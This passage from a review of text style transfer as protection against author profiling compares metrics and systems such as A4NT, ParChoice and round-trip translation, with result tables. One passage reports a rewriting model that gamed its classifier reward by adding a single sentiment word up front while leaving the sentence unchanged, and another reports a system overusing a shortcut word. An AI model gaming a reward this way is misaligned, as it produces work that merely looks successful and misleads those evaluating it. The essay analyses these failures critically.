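With two labels, the style score is 100% minus the accuracy of a fixed attacker who uses the same classifier to guess the original label. A perfect score therefore means that the classifier assigns every output the opposite label. The ideal score for privacy is 50%, which a style transfer researcher would see as a system that fails half the time.

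Judging by privacy reverses the ranking of some published systems. Tag and Generate has the better style score for gender, at 82.2%, which is close to complete inversion. The French-pivot system by Prabhumoye and colleagues reached 57.0%. If the two classifiers were about equally good, an author seeking privacy should prefer the French-pivot system, although a stronger attacker might still infer gender from either system's output.

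If the system instead rewrites every review towards the same gender, a perfect score means that this particular classifier can no longer tell the writers' genders apart. But the classifier was trained on the original reviews, where it could rely on the strongest clues, and not on texts with those clues removed. Troiano and colleagues point out that research on authors' traits tacitly assumes that writers do not hide them, and anyone who uses a rewriting program breaks that assumption.

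In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) found that a system can satisfy a classifier by changing very little. They trained a language model with rewards based on the scores themselves. Without two safeguards they later added, the model learned to put one strongly positive or negative word at the start of a Yelp sentence and leave the rest almost unchanged. Its style score was 95.2%, but fell to 58.4% when the researchers deleted the first word of each output. A system for changing gender could do the same by putting "bro" before a woman's tweet, and an attacker who ignored the first word would see nearly the original text.

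In the Amazon training data, the word "game" appeared 7,548 times in negative reviews and 58 times in positive ones, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut for identifying bad reviews. A system trained against a fixed classifier used "game" 291 times when it rewrote 500 positive reviews, none of which had contained the word. The problem was not visible in either score. The system's style score was 83.2%, compared with 62.2% for Liu and colleagues' final system, and their BLEU scores against human rewrites were almost the same (29.0 and 30.1). Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by continuing to train the classifier alongside the system.

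A finer measure of style doesn't solve the privacy problem either. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) proposed scoring how far the classifier's probabilities move, with a penalty for moves in the wrong direction. Their score correlated slightly better with human ratings of the change in sentiment than the usual one did (0.558 against 0.537). Applied to gender, it would give 0.4 to a review that went from 90% likely to be by a woman to 50%, and 0.8 to one that went from 90% to 10%. The system that overshoots 50% would still get the higher score.

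### Scoring what should stay the same

The content score, BLEU, is flawed even for ordinary style transfer because it counts required changes of style as lost content. Mir and colleagues studied this with three systems on Yelp sentiment: the cross-aligned autoencoder, a related autoencoder with a separate decoder for each style, and the full delete-and-replace method of Li and colleagues. Three raters judged 244 outputs from each system for every aspect of quality.

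The raters hardly agreed when they compared whole sentences for content. Their kappa was 0.173, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mir and colleagues then used a simple classifier to find the words most strongly tied to either sentiment, and replaced them with a placeholder in both sentences. This made "The girls up front incompetent" and "the girls up front are amazing" nearly identical. Kappa rose to 0.297, which is still low. The automatic score that best matched the human ratings of the masked sentences measured how far the words of one sentence, as points in an embedding space, must move to reach the words of the other. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.483, compared with 0.429 for BLEU.

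Perplexity did not correlate significantly with human judgments of naturalness. Mir and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained to distinguish a system's outputs from human sentences. Its choice of the more natural of two sentences matched human judgments about 66% of the time. Of the proposed scores, this one is the closest to a privacy attack, because such a classifier could help someone spot rewritten texts, but it isn't trained to recover the attribute that the rewriting changed.

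Mir and colleagues also varied each system's settings and found that content preservation and naturalness fell as the change in style grew. Comparing systems at only one setting each can therefore mislead. Two of the systems looked very different at some settings but performed similarly over the whole range. *Text Style Transfer* extends the experiment to formality, where there was again a trade-off between changing style and preserving content.

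A rewrite that changes style strongly can still preserve content. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared human ratings of individual outputs across several datasets. The ratings for style and content had a correlation of −0.34 in the sentiment data from Mir and colleagues, but 0.39 for formality and 0.71 for one set of simplified sentences. The positive correlations probably arise because a system that works well on a given sentence often succeeds at both, even though the same system loses content when pushed to change style more.

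Pauli and colleagues mainly asked whether the usual content scores work. They tested eight on existing data, then built a test set of 500 rewrites in six tasks, including sentiment, politeness and formality. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that kept the content but changed the style and wording a lot, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. In one rewrite with an error, a headline about China's president having lunch with Brazil's president became "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". Three people rated each rewrite, with high agreement.

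| Content score | Average correlation with human ratings, existing system outputs | Correlation with human ratings, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU against source | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings in context | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| New likelihood score, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, asked for a rating | 0.64 | 0.82 |

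The researchers gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the requested style along with the two sentences so it could allow for the changes that the style required. They think similarity looked like a good measure of content in older results because successful outputs in the existing data happened to resemble their sources. They designed the new set around cases that mislead similarity scores, so the correlation of −0.17 shows how badly BLEU can fail but is little evidence of how often it does.

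Their own score also takes the style into account. For each word of the output, a language model computes the word's probability under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat),

where n is the number of words in the output. A word lowers the score substantially only if it is improbable under all three instructions.

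This fix makes sense for style transfer, but it could make things worse for an author who wants to hide her gender without lying. If a system is told to make a review sound as if a man wrote it, "wife" may become a probable replacement for "husband", and the score would then barely penalize the false statement. Masking has the same weakness, because "husband" and "wife" would be among the first words a gender classifier picked out. Neither group of researchers tested gender, so this is an inference from how the scores work.

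### Why privacy went unmeasured

Adelani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had evaluated the popular style transfer methods for both privacy and usefulness in later tasks. A few early systems were tested against an attacker, but this was unusual. Style transfer papers rarely explain why they omit this test, so the explanations below combine documented facts with inferences about their effect.

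The best-supported explanation for leaving out privacy is that most researchers wanted to control generated text. Subramanian and colleagues present their method as a way to control several attributes at once, and *Text Style Transfer* lists writing tools, marketing and chatbots as the main applications. This aim plausibly determined the tests, though that is an inference. A company that wants a more formal chatbot needs to know whether its replies sound formal, and nobody is trying to guess what they sounded like before. This would also explain why researchers used the same standard scores when the attribute was gender. Prabhumoye and colleagues, for example, tested their gender system for style, meaning and fluency.

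Toshevska and Gievska list 22 papers that use Yelp reviews labelled by sentiment and only three that use the version labelled by gender. The sentiment of a review isn't private, since its author normally publishes a star rating beside it. An attacker who recovered the original sentiment of a rewritten complaint would learn only what the customer had meant to make public. Researchers who worked mainly on this task therefore had little reason to consider such an attack, though this is also an inference.

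Even the gender data were better suited to reversing the attribute than to hiding it. According to *Text Style Transfer*, Prabhumoye and colleagues split the reviews into sentences and removed those that seemed gender-neutral, leaving about 1.6 million for each gender. A system trained on the remaining sentences had few examples of neutral writing, which is what a person hiding her gender would want.

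A lack of suitable labels only partly explains why privacy was rarely tested. Testing privacy and usefulness on the same reviews requires a sensitive label and a task label for each one. The most popular data lacked this pairing, which made the test inconvenient, and Adelani and colleagues had to match two Yelp collections to get both labels. But other datasets already had both in 2018. Subramanian and colleagues had assembled about 2.7 million Yelp reviews labeled for gender, sentiment and type of business, and Elazar and Goldberg had tweets labeled for dialect and emoji sentiment.

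The content scores probably also favoured systems that did less to protect privacy. When "thank u papi" comes back from a round trip through Chinese as "Thank you dad", only one of the three words survives, so source BLEU is close to zero. A system that keeps "u" and "papi" scores much better, but it keeps the clues to the author's background. Researchers also use such scores to develop their systems. Liu and colleagues chose the starting point for the second stage of their training by the highest average of style accuracy and BLEU. When the attribute is a trait of the author, this probably favours versions of the model that change the clues the classifier detects and copy the rest.

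Researchers in information security were already studying attackers who try to identify who wrote a text. In 2012, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt published a study of how writers can evade authorship recognition. According to Troiano and colleagues, the study's attempts to hide authors by machine translation failed because the authors remained recognisable. Troiano and colleagues also trace the transfer of gender and age back to attempts to defeat authorship recognition. But later researchers who changed these traits mostly used the standard style transfer scores, which came largely from machine translation, rather than testing whether the author could still be recognised.

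### Privacy in the surveys and in recent papers

Surveys of style transfer now mention privacy more often, but they don't include it in the evaluation. Toshevska and Gievska name two objectives for evaluation, preserving the content and producing the target style. They also report that classifiers can identify an author's gender or age from particular words with 80% accuracy. Privacy researchers would consider this a threat, but Toshevska and Gievska suggest using such findings to build assistants that match the user's style.

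The ethics section of *Text Style Transfer* covers fake reviews, political bots and forged documents. It discusses the link between style and identity as a risk that someone will imitate another writer, but does not discuss writers who want to go unrecognised. Troiano and colleagues warn more directly that inferring traits from text could breach people's privacy and worsen discrimination. Yet the evaluations of gender transfer they review mostly use the standard measures, and their own section on evaluation discusses only content, style and fluency.

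*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy and security first among its application areas. It discusses hiding the identity of whistleblowers and dissidents, and cites work from 2022 in which language models imitated another author's style well enough to fool authorship detectors. But it describes evaluation using the same three scores. It identifies imperfect classifiers, missing context and poor measures of content as problems with evaluation, without mentioning an attacker. Its discussion of privacy as an ethical issue concerns the gender and age labels that researchers collect to train the systems.

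The standard scoring method was still in use in 2025. Pauli and colleagues describe the same three dimensions and cite seven papers from 2023 and 2024 that score style with a trained classifier. They recommend changes that would make the style and content scores more accurate, but they do not include privacy as a dimension. In 2026, Liu and Koehn also scored their round-trip system on style and BLEU without testing it against an attacker, though none of their styles was a trait of the author. These two papers show that the old scores are still used, but they are too few to show how many recent systems for changing authors' traits have been tested against an attacker.

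## The few early systems that were tested against an attacker

Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups ran a profiling classifier on rewritten text. Nearly all of these attackers were fixed, meaning they were not retrained on the rewritten text. With two labels, a style score is already one minus a fixed attacker's accuracy. These tests went further than a style score because they used classifiers that the rewriting system had not trained against, compared the results with chance and, in two cases, also tested the rewritten text on a second task.

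### Replacing gendered words

Reddy and Knight changed the apparent gender of tweets and Yelp reviews one word at a time. They assumed that the user cannot see the attacker's classifier but has similar labelled texts and knows that the classifier counts words. For each word f and gender y, their program computes

nPMI(f, y) = log[P(f, y) / (P(f) P(y))] / (−log P(f, y)),

which is positive when the word occurs more often in that gender's texts than it would by chance. It then subtracts the value for the other gender. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a balanced corpus, and women account for 80% of its uses. Its nPMI is 0.066 for women and −0.108 for men, so its association with men is −0.174. If the user wants to sound male, the negative sign makes the word a candidate for replacement.

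A replacement must be similar enough in use to the original word and more strongly associated with men. Among the words that qualify, the program picks the one that best fits the two words on either side, even if another is more male. The new word can therefore still lean female, but less than the original did.

Reddy and Knight used data from 945,951 Twitter users and 432,983 Yelp users. They assigned 45% of the users to the attacker, 45% to the rewriting program and 10% to testing, so the program never saw the attacker's training texts. When every test user asked to pass as the other gender, the attacker assigned the requested gender significantly more often than it had on the unmodified texts. This result measures imitation, and an attacker who knew of the requests could reverse its guesses.

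The Yelp test also left out the hardest cases. Reddy and Knight had removed reviews of businesses where over 80% of the reviewers were the same gender, because they thought it futile to disguise words such as "pedicure" without distorting the message. They did not ask anyone to rate meaning or fluency. They judged most substitutions harmless, such as "buddy" for "friend", but the program also replaced "Lafayette" with "Plano" and "burgers" with "paninis".

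### A network trained against a profiler

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *A4NT*, trained a whole rewriting network to fool a profiler. (This is the system that wrote "it was so boring hilarious".) One encoder reads the sentence, and a separate decoder for each direction, such as teenager to adult, writes the new one. For a sentence s, a rewrite s′ and a target group y, the loss is

L = −w₁ log p(y | s′) − w₂ log p(s | s′) − w₃ log M(s′).

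The first term is small when a classifier assigns the rewrite to the target group. Meanwhile, that classifier keeps learning to tell rewrites from real texts. The second is small when the network that rewrites in the opposite direction could recover the original, as in back-translation. The third is small when a language model M, trained on the target group's writing, assigns the rewrite a high probability. Another version of the system replaced the second term with the distance between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, and had no language model.

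The main data were the posts of 19,320 bloggers in two age groups, teenagers aged 13 to 18 and adults aged 23 to 45. A second set contained 372 speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, with placeholders instead of the names of people and organisations. The attacker used all of a blogger's posts, or a whole speech, to assign each label. The table gives the attacker's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of a group's members it finds. METEOR measures overlap with the original from 0 to 1 and counts synonyms as matches.

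| Text | Age: F1 | Age: METEOR | Gender: F1 | Gender: METEOR | Speaker: F1 | Speaker: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.54 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Original | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding version | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Reconstruction version | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Reconstruction and language model | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

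Shetty and colleagues explain that a score near chance is better than zero because an attacker who detects the rewriting can flip the answers. But they counted every score below chance as a success. By their own argument, the 0.00 for the speeches is the worst result in the table. The speeches had also lost most of their meaning. For example, "That's how our democracy works" became "that's how our horrible horrible trade deals."

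They then trained ten more age classifiers on original blogs only. These had other designs and sizes, and the rewriting network had never faced them. They averaged an F1 of 0.85 on the original blogs and 0.53 on the output of the last version in the table, where the best of them scored 0.62. The disguise therefore also worked against unfamiliar classifiers, though less well than against the familiar one. The average of 0.53 is close to chance (0.54), but this doesn't show that the hiding was perfect. Since the best classifier scored 0.62, others must have scored below the average. Classifiers that are reliably right and ones that are reliably wrong both help an attacker, but their scores cancel out in an average.

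In a study with human judges, the system's sentences scored 4.51 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, compared with 4.16 for sentences translated into another language and back with Google's translator. Sentences that the system left unchanged automatically received a 5. The judges also saw sentences produced at a mild setting, at which the attacker still scored 0.79 on single sentences, compared with 0.9 on the originals.

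The system changed a text's meaning when the subject matter revealed the writer's age. When an adult wrote about telling his wife that he loved her, the system changed his wife to his "crush", and it changed a teenager's interesting day "at skool" to one "at wedding". Shetty and colleagues saw no obvious way to hide age in such sentences without changing the words that reveal it.

### Making the style unreadable

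*A4NT* disguises one group's writing as another's. Emmery, Manjavacas and Chrupała (2018), in *Style Obfuscation by Invariance*, argued that this goal causes much of the damage to meaning, because swapping "wife" for "husband" is the easiest way to fool a classifier. They tried to make the attacker uncertain instead. Their autoencoder has a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and a style classifier. The layer passes the sentence vector to the classifier unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal sent back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to hide the style from the classifier.

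They tested it on five English versions of the Bible, where the attacker had to identify which version a verse came from. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, they trained a translation system on matched verses, but nobody has matched text like this for authors' traits. Four raters scored how well 20 outputs from each of three systems kept the original meaning, from 1 (broken) to 3 (intact).

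| System | Attacker's accuracy | BLEU against source | Meaning (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 86.6% | 100.0 | – |
| Autoencoder | 84.4% | 79.5 | – |
| With gradient reversal | 70.8% | 60.0 | – |
| With reversal and a style label for the decoder | 38.3% | 51.9 | 2.12 |
| The same, with random noise in the vector | 24.6% | 30.0 | 1.35 |
| Translation between versions | 8.0% | 34.9 | 1.88 |

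Gradient reversal alone left the attacker at 70.8% accuracy, consistent with the weak discriminators in the earlier tests on latent vectors. The large drop came from also giving the decoder a style label, which is partly imitation. Accuracy came close to chance only with added noise, and raters then found the meaning mostly broken. Even without noise, a verse saying that a young ox will take his rest in a ruined town became one in which the ox "shall take his work".

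The Bible is also a favourable case because all five versions say the same thing, so the content cannot reveal the label. In other text it can, as when a mention of a trip to a spa reveals an author's gender. Emmery and colleagues left age and gender for later work.

An accuracy below chance reveals less when there are five labels than when there are two. If a classifier never picks the right one of k equally common labels and spreads its errors evenly, its answer still provides log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits of information about the true label. That is the full 1 bit for two labels but only 0.32 of 2.32 bits for five, so the 8.0% in the last row reveals far less than the same accuracy would for gender.

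Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting*, started from a round trip through French and added a privacy loss to the step back into English. One version uses an adversarial classifier that tries to read the attribute from the decoder's internal states. The other uses what they call a fairness risk. They first train a separate translator on each group's text, then penalise the shared translator for departing from whichever group's translator differs from it most:

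R = max over groups a of Σ |log P(yᵢ) − log P(yᵢ | a)|,

where yᵢ is the i-th word and both probabilities also depend on the French text and the words before it. Suppose the women's translator gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the men's gives it 0.1. For that word alone, the penalty is smallest at the geometric mean, 0.2, so the shared translator learns to use the word less than women do and more than men do.

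Xu and colleagues derive this from the condition that the output should be independent of the attribute given the input. That condition only stops the rewriter from adding information about the group, so it doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker cannot infer the attribute. A program that copies every sentence meets the condition, because it treats the same sentence alike whoever wrote it, but it hides nothing. This may be why Xu and colleagues found that the fairness version kept meaning and fluency better while the adversarial version leaked less.

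They tested both on Yelp reviews labelled by gender, on the DIAL tweets, and on Facebook comments labelled by party. Each comment was given the party of the member of Congress whose post it answered, so a Republican who complained on a Democrat's page counted as a Democrat. On the DIAL tweets, they also used a sentiment task to check whether rewriting preserved sentiment. The attacker was a logistic regression on the 3,000 most frequent words, trained on separate original texts. It beat human annotators by more than 10% on all three datasets. The annotators couldn't tell whether a man or a woman had written "the food is delicious", but the classifier often classified such sentences correctly.

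Xu and colleagues took 50% as the ideal accuracy for the attacker. Another of their scores counts every rewrite that makes the true attribute less probable to the classifier, so a system can do well on it by pushing the classifier past 50% toward the wrong attribute. On the DIAL tweets, the attacker's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 74.9% with a mild privacy setting and to 65.8% with a stronger one. Similarity to the original (GLEU, a relative of BLEU) was 24.8 with the mild setting and 9.7 with the stronger one.

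*IDT* (2024), which attacks the profiler by changing selected words, later did better than adversarial back-translation on privacy and usefulness combined, but human judges found the back-translated text clearly more fluent.

### Meaning that survives only in copies

The high human ratings for *A4NT* fell when other researchers removed the unchanged sentences. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, compared *A4NT* with the cross-aligned autoencoder and the French-pivot system of Prabhumoye and colleagues. They also built ParChoice, which generates many paraphrases of a sentence by rule. It replaces words and phrases using paraphrase databases, turns active sentences passive, and adds or removes small typing errors. It then picks the paraphrase that a stand-in profiler scores as most typical of the target group. In the version shown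 here, the stand-in was trained on different texts than the attacker and had a different design.

Gröndahl and Asokan read 100 rewrites per system and dataset and counted the acceptable paraphrases. Each dataset had two labels, and the attacker classified one sentence at a time. It was right on 83% of the original Yelp sentences and 62% of those from the blogs.

| System | Yelp gender: acceptable | Yelp gender: attacker's accuracy | Blog age: acceptable | Blog age: attacker's accuracy |
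|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 2% | 52% | 15% | 47% |
| French pivot | 3% | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| *A4NT* | 31% | 67% | 44% | 52% |
| ParChoice | 54% | 47% | 59% | 40% |

The French-pivot system hides gender perfectly if judged only by the attacker's accuracy, but it does so largely by discarding what the text says. On two smaller datasets, one of them the Obama and Trump speeches, the system and the autoencoder produced almost no acceptable paraphrases and mostly repeated words common in the target author's texts.

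For *A4NT*, the share of acceptable rewrites on the blogs fell from 44% to 2% once Gröndahl and Asokan excluded exact copies. Twenty participants then rated only changed sentences from the Yelp data, on a scale from 0 to 5. *A4NT* averaged 1.7, the autoencoder 0.8, the French pivot 0.9 and ParChoice 2.7. *A4NT*'s score was lower than the earlier 4.51 for several reasons. Shetty and colleagues had included copies and used blogs, whereas for Yelp Gröndahl and Asokan trained *A4NT* themselves and had the resources for only 100,000 sentences in its adversarial stage. This limited training did not affect the 2% figure, which comes from the blog model that Shetty and colleagues had published.

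A user might treat a bad rewrite as a draft and correct it. Gröndahl and Asokan simulated this by repairing the meaning of 100 Yelp rewrites with as few changes as possible. Much of the three neural systems' protection had come from their errors, and the repairs removed it. The attacker's accuracy on the repaired texts was only 9 to 14 points lower than on the originals for these systems, compared with 31 points lower for ParChoice.

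ParChoice has weaknesses too. Gröndahl and Asokan judged its paraphrases themselves, and the participants rated only 41% of its changed sentences 4 or better. The attacker's 40% accuracy on blog age is below chance, and Gröndahl and Asokan score systems by how far accuracy drops, which rewards partial inversion. Retraining the attacker on rewritten text also undid most of the protection, except when the program chose its paraphrases at random.

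An attacker may be able to defeat a system without seeing any rewritten text. Mutant-X, another system in their comparison, repeatedly swaps words and checks each attempt against the attacker's own classifier. On documents by five authors, it fooled that classifier 60% of the time. When the researchers retrained the same kind of classifier on the same original documents, changing only the randomness in training, Mutant-X fooled it 17% of the time. A system tuned to one classifier can thus fail against a nearly identical one, so the *A4NT* test needed its ten unfamiliar classifiers.

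### Pooling the styles

Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick rewrote every group's text towards one shared style. They borrowed the training method of He and colleagues, but here the unseen counterpart of each sentence is in the shared style, and M language models, one per group, jointly define that style in one of two ways:

minimal: p(ȳ) = (1/M) Σⱼ pⱼ(ȳ),

maximal: p(ȳ) ∝ Πₜ minⱼ pⱼ(ȳₜ | earlier words).

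The minimal form is meant to keep only the stylistic features the groups share, and the maximal form to combine the features of all the groups. To check this, the researchers divided Yelp sentences into three random groups and misspelled five common words in each, so that "great" always appeared as "00great00" in one group. The minimal form corrected 99.2% of the misspellings. The maximal form corrected 45.2% and spread misspellings to 46.4% of the correctly spelled words in the other groups. A classifier identified the group correctly 33.5% of the time after the minimal form was applied and 35.0% after the maximal form, compared with 33.3% by chance.

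The formulas help explain the difference. Two of the three language models have seen only the spelling "great" and the third has seen only "00great00", so the average is twice as high for "great". The minimum is almost zero for both spellings, because each is missing from at least one model's training text. The maximal form therefore favours neither spelling, which would account for figures near one half.

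With two groups, neither spelling can have a majority, which may be one reason the minimal form did little on blogs by teenagers and adults until the researchers added a penalty on revealing words. A word's style score is (max f − min f) / max f, where f is its relative frequency in each group. Before choosing a word, the decoder subtracts γ times the style score from the word's own score. A word four times as common among teenagers as among adults has a style score of 0.75, so with γ = 25 the decoder subtracts 18.75, which practically bans the word.

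The researchers also tested usefulness by using a classifier to predict whether the blogger was a student or worked in the arts. In one test, 80% of the students were teenagers and 80% of the arts bloggers were adults. In the other, age and occupation were unrelated.

| Text | Age classifier's accuracy | Age answers given with over 75% confidence | Occupation accuracy, related to age | Occupation accuracy, unrelated to age |
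|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 14.2% | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| *A4NT* | 61.3% | 15.7% | 54.7% | 53.5% |
| Minimal | 64.2% | 14.0% | 65.3% | 56.2% |
| Minimal, γ = 25 | 60.9% | 4.8% | 65.1% | 53.6% |
| Minimal, γ = 40 | 59.8% | 2.5% | 59.6% | 53.2% |
| Maximal | 64.0% | 14.2% | 65.4% | 55.5% |

Where age and occupation were related, pooling with γ = 25 hid age about as well as *A4NT* and kept the text far more useful for predicting occupation. That advantage vanished where age could not help to predict occupation. Text from both systems then scored about 53.5% on occupation, with chance at 50%, so each system had removed more than half of an already weak signal. Human judges found the pooled text closer in meaning to the original than *A4NT*'s text for 72% of sentences, but they saw the minimal form of pooling without the penalty, and that form barely affected the age classifier.

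On the DIAL tweets, pooling with the penalty lowered the attacker's accuracy from 86.3% to 62.1%, with a GLEU of 17.2. Both the attacker's accuracy and the GLEU were better than with the stronger setting of Xu and colleagues. On the PAN16 tweets, pooling with the penalty lowered the attacker's accuracy on age from 64.6% to 54.2%, but its accuracy on whether a tweet was part of a conversation fell only from 75.8% to 73.3%.

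On the blogs, the classifier labeled single sentences, although a profiler could read everything a blogger had written. In the tests by Shetty and colleagues, the gender classifier's F1 was 0.52 on single sentences, hardly better than guessing, but 0.75 on whole blogs. Age accuracy could likewise be much higher per blogger than the 60% per sentence, but Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not measure it.

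### Imitation compared with a common style

How well imitation protects depends on how many people do it. Suppose a site has equal numbers of teenagers and adults, an attacker's classifier is always right about original blogs, and the same share of each group uses a program that perfectly imitates the other group. The share of adult-sounding blogs written by teenagers then equals the share of bloggers who use the program. If 1% use it, the attacker is 99% sure that a disguised teenager is an adult. If half use it, the attacker learns nothing, and if everyone does, the attacker reverses every answer and is always right. Reddy and Knight mention users who might have half of their writing classified one way and half the other, which would have a similar effect within one person's texts.

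If teenagers and adults use a perfect common style equally often, a neutral blog is as likely to come from a teenager as from an adult, however many people use the style. But if 30 teenagers and 10 adults use it, an attacker who knows this will be right 75% of the time by guessing that a neutral blog is a teenager's. The common style doesn't mislead anyone about the author's age, and it may show that the author used a program.

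The experiments don't show which approach loses more meaning, because the systems differ in much besides their goal. An older rule-based program that pushed features of the text towards their average lowered the F1 on blog age from 0.84 to 0.77, with a METEOR of 0.55. *A4NT* lowered it to 0.44 with a METEOR of 0.69, so imitation did better on both measures here. Shetty and colleagues blame the older program's fixed rules, such as dictionary synonyms, rather than its goal.

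In principle, rewriting a sentence in a common style can keep it true when imitating another group would make it false. Xu and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose "18 years" of experience suggests an age over 40. "More than 10 years" is vaguer but still true, while imitating a younger engineer would mean inventing a number. However, none of these systems checks that a replacement is true. The penalty on revealing words also makes everyone's writing more uniform. On the blogs, the ratio of distinct words to total words fell from 3.2% to 1.5% at γ = 25 and to 1.0% at γ = 40.

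Neither approach handles subject matter well. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that the age classifier's accuracy fell so little because the classifier relied partly on what the bloggers wrote about. A teenager's post about an exam still mentions the exam after it is rewritten in a common style, and a system that imitates adults may change the setting to an office.

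## The 2021 comparison of five systems on privacy and usefulness

Gröndahl and Asokan had found that two popular style transfer systems fooled a profiler largely by losing what the text said. They judged that loss by reading the rewrites, without testing them on a second task. Adelani and colleagues wanted to measure both privacy and usefulness for the popular systems, which they said had "never been evaluated for both privacy and utility preservation in downstream tasks". The claim applies only to those systems. Xu and colleagues had already run a sentiment classifier on their rewritten tweets in 2019, but they had built their rewriter for privacy, and their attacker only counted words.

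### Five trained systems and six languages

Adelani and colleagues compared five systems from all three families. Two of them, the cross-aligned autoencoder and the French-pivot system of Prabhumoye and colleagues, rely on a latent vector. Two others, a model by Lample, Subramanian and colleagues and the probabilistic model by He and colleagues, treat the change of style as translation. The fifth, Tag and Generate, replaces style markers. The researchers trained each system separately on 100,000 DIAL tweets, 200,000 Yelp texts and 5,000 VerbMobil utterances.

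The alternative was round-trip translation through German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Russian or Chinese with mBART-50, a Facebook translation model that needed no further training.

The researchers reported F1 scores for the fixed BERT attacker and for the BERT classifier on the utility task, which was sentiment classification or, for VerbMobil, dialogue act classification. They measured overlap with the original text using METEOR, and fluency as the share of outputs that a separate classifier labeled grammatical.

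### Dialect in tweets

| DIAL tweets | Attacker's F1 on dialect | Sentiment F1 | METEOR | Accepted as grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.79 | 75.13 | 100 | 48.40% |
| Via German | 81.37 | 73.84 | 47.47 | 51.83% |
| Via Russian | 78.81 | 73.00 | 42.98 | 50.38% |
| Via French | 77.72 | 72.60 | 41.78 | 54.88% |
| Via Japanese | 73.77 | 72.00 | 34.63 | 62.22% |
| Via Spanish | 69.44 | 70.33 | 32.76 | 63.50% |
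| Via Chinese | 66.65 | 71.68 | 27.61 | 80.95% |
| Tag and Generate | 44.34 | 69.74 | 42.30 | 23.18% |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 35.37 | 61.63 | 12.84 | 22.08% |
| He and colleagues | 28.13 | 66.18 | 25.04 | 30.28% |
| Lample and colleagues | 18.11 | 64.68 | 19.95 | 43.87% |
| French pivot | 13.99 | 54.16 | 5.03 | 10.60% |

The round trip through Chinese lowered the attacker's F1 from 88.79 to 66.65 and kept 95% of the sentiment score. The 95% overstates how much sentiment was kept by a little, because a classifier that guesses between two equally common labels already scores about 50. Measured from 50, the Chinese round trip removed 57% of the attacker's advantage and 14% of the sentiment classifier's, which is still a good tradeoff. The correction makes a much larger difference for the French-pivot system, whose sentiment score of 54.16 is 72% of the original score but only 17% of the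 original advantage over guessing.

The six languages rank in the same order by METEOR as by the attacker's F1, so the attacker did better when more of the original wording survived translation. Distance between languages doesn't explain the order by itself, because translating through Spanish hid dialect better than translating through Japanese or Russian. Adelani and colleagues left the effect of language and translation quality to later work.

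The grammar scores on this dataset need some care to interpret because the attribute being removed is dialect. The grammar classifier accepted fewer than half of the original tweets but 81% of those translated into Chinese and back, and translation models mostly write standard English. A program that turns dialect into standard English could therefore improve its privacy and "fluency" scores with the same change.

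Adelani and colleagues also copied two rows of results from Xu and colleagues into their table and judged round-trip translation through Chinese to be similar or better. The copied figures, 65.75 and 74.85, aren't comparable with the rest of the column, because they are accuracies of a logistic regression and the others are F1 scores of BERT. One of the rows comes from a version that Xu and colleagues also ran on political comments, where it produced an empty sentence for every input and their attacker was right exactly 50% of the time.

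### Gender in phone calls and reviews

| Text | VerbMobil: attacker | VerbMobil: dialogue act | VerbMobil: METEOR | Yelp: attacker | Yelp: sentiment | Yelp: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.24 | 59.73 | 100 | 87.92 | 97.55 | 100 |
| Via German | 67.09 | 54.19 | 41.21 | 82.37 | 95.45 | 52.42 |
| Via Spanish | 62.58 | 50.47 | 31.38 | 76.51 | 91.54 | 38.89 |
| Via French | 67.98 | 52.69 | 36.77 | 76.48 | 91.80 | 40.63 |
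| Via Japanese | 65.23 | 45.52 | 21.71 | 71.98 | 92.39 | 35.47 |
| Via Russian | 68.73 | 52.56 | 39.27 | 79.11 | 94.17 | 45.17 |
| Via Chinese | 63.96 | 51.70 | 25.80 | 72.85 | 92.22 | 34.40 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 49.71 | 23.06 | 6.30 | 68.72 | 88.37 | 40.18 |
| French pivot | 66.51 | 18.06 | 1.69 | 51.00 | 71.00 | 24.03 |
| Lample and colleagues | 59.97 | 29.49 | 13.95 | 68.92 | 90.71 | 45.67 |
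| He and colleagues | 61.42 | 31.66 | 17.34 | 50.43 | 82.99 | 34.55 |
| Tag and Generate | 69.66 | 36.40 | 7.40 | 33.64 | 79.49 | 36.30 |

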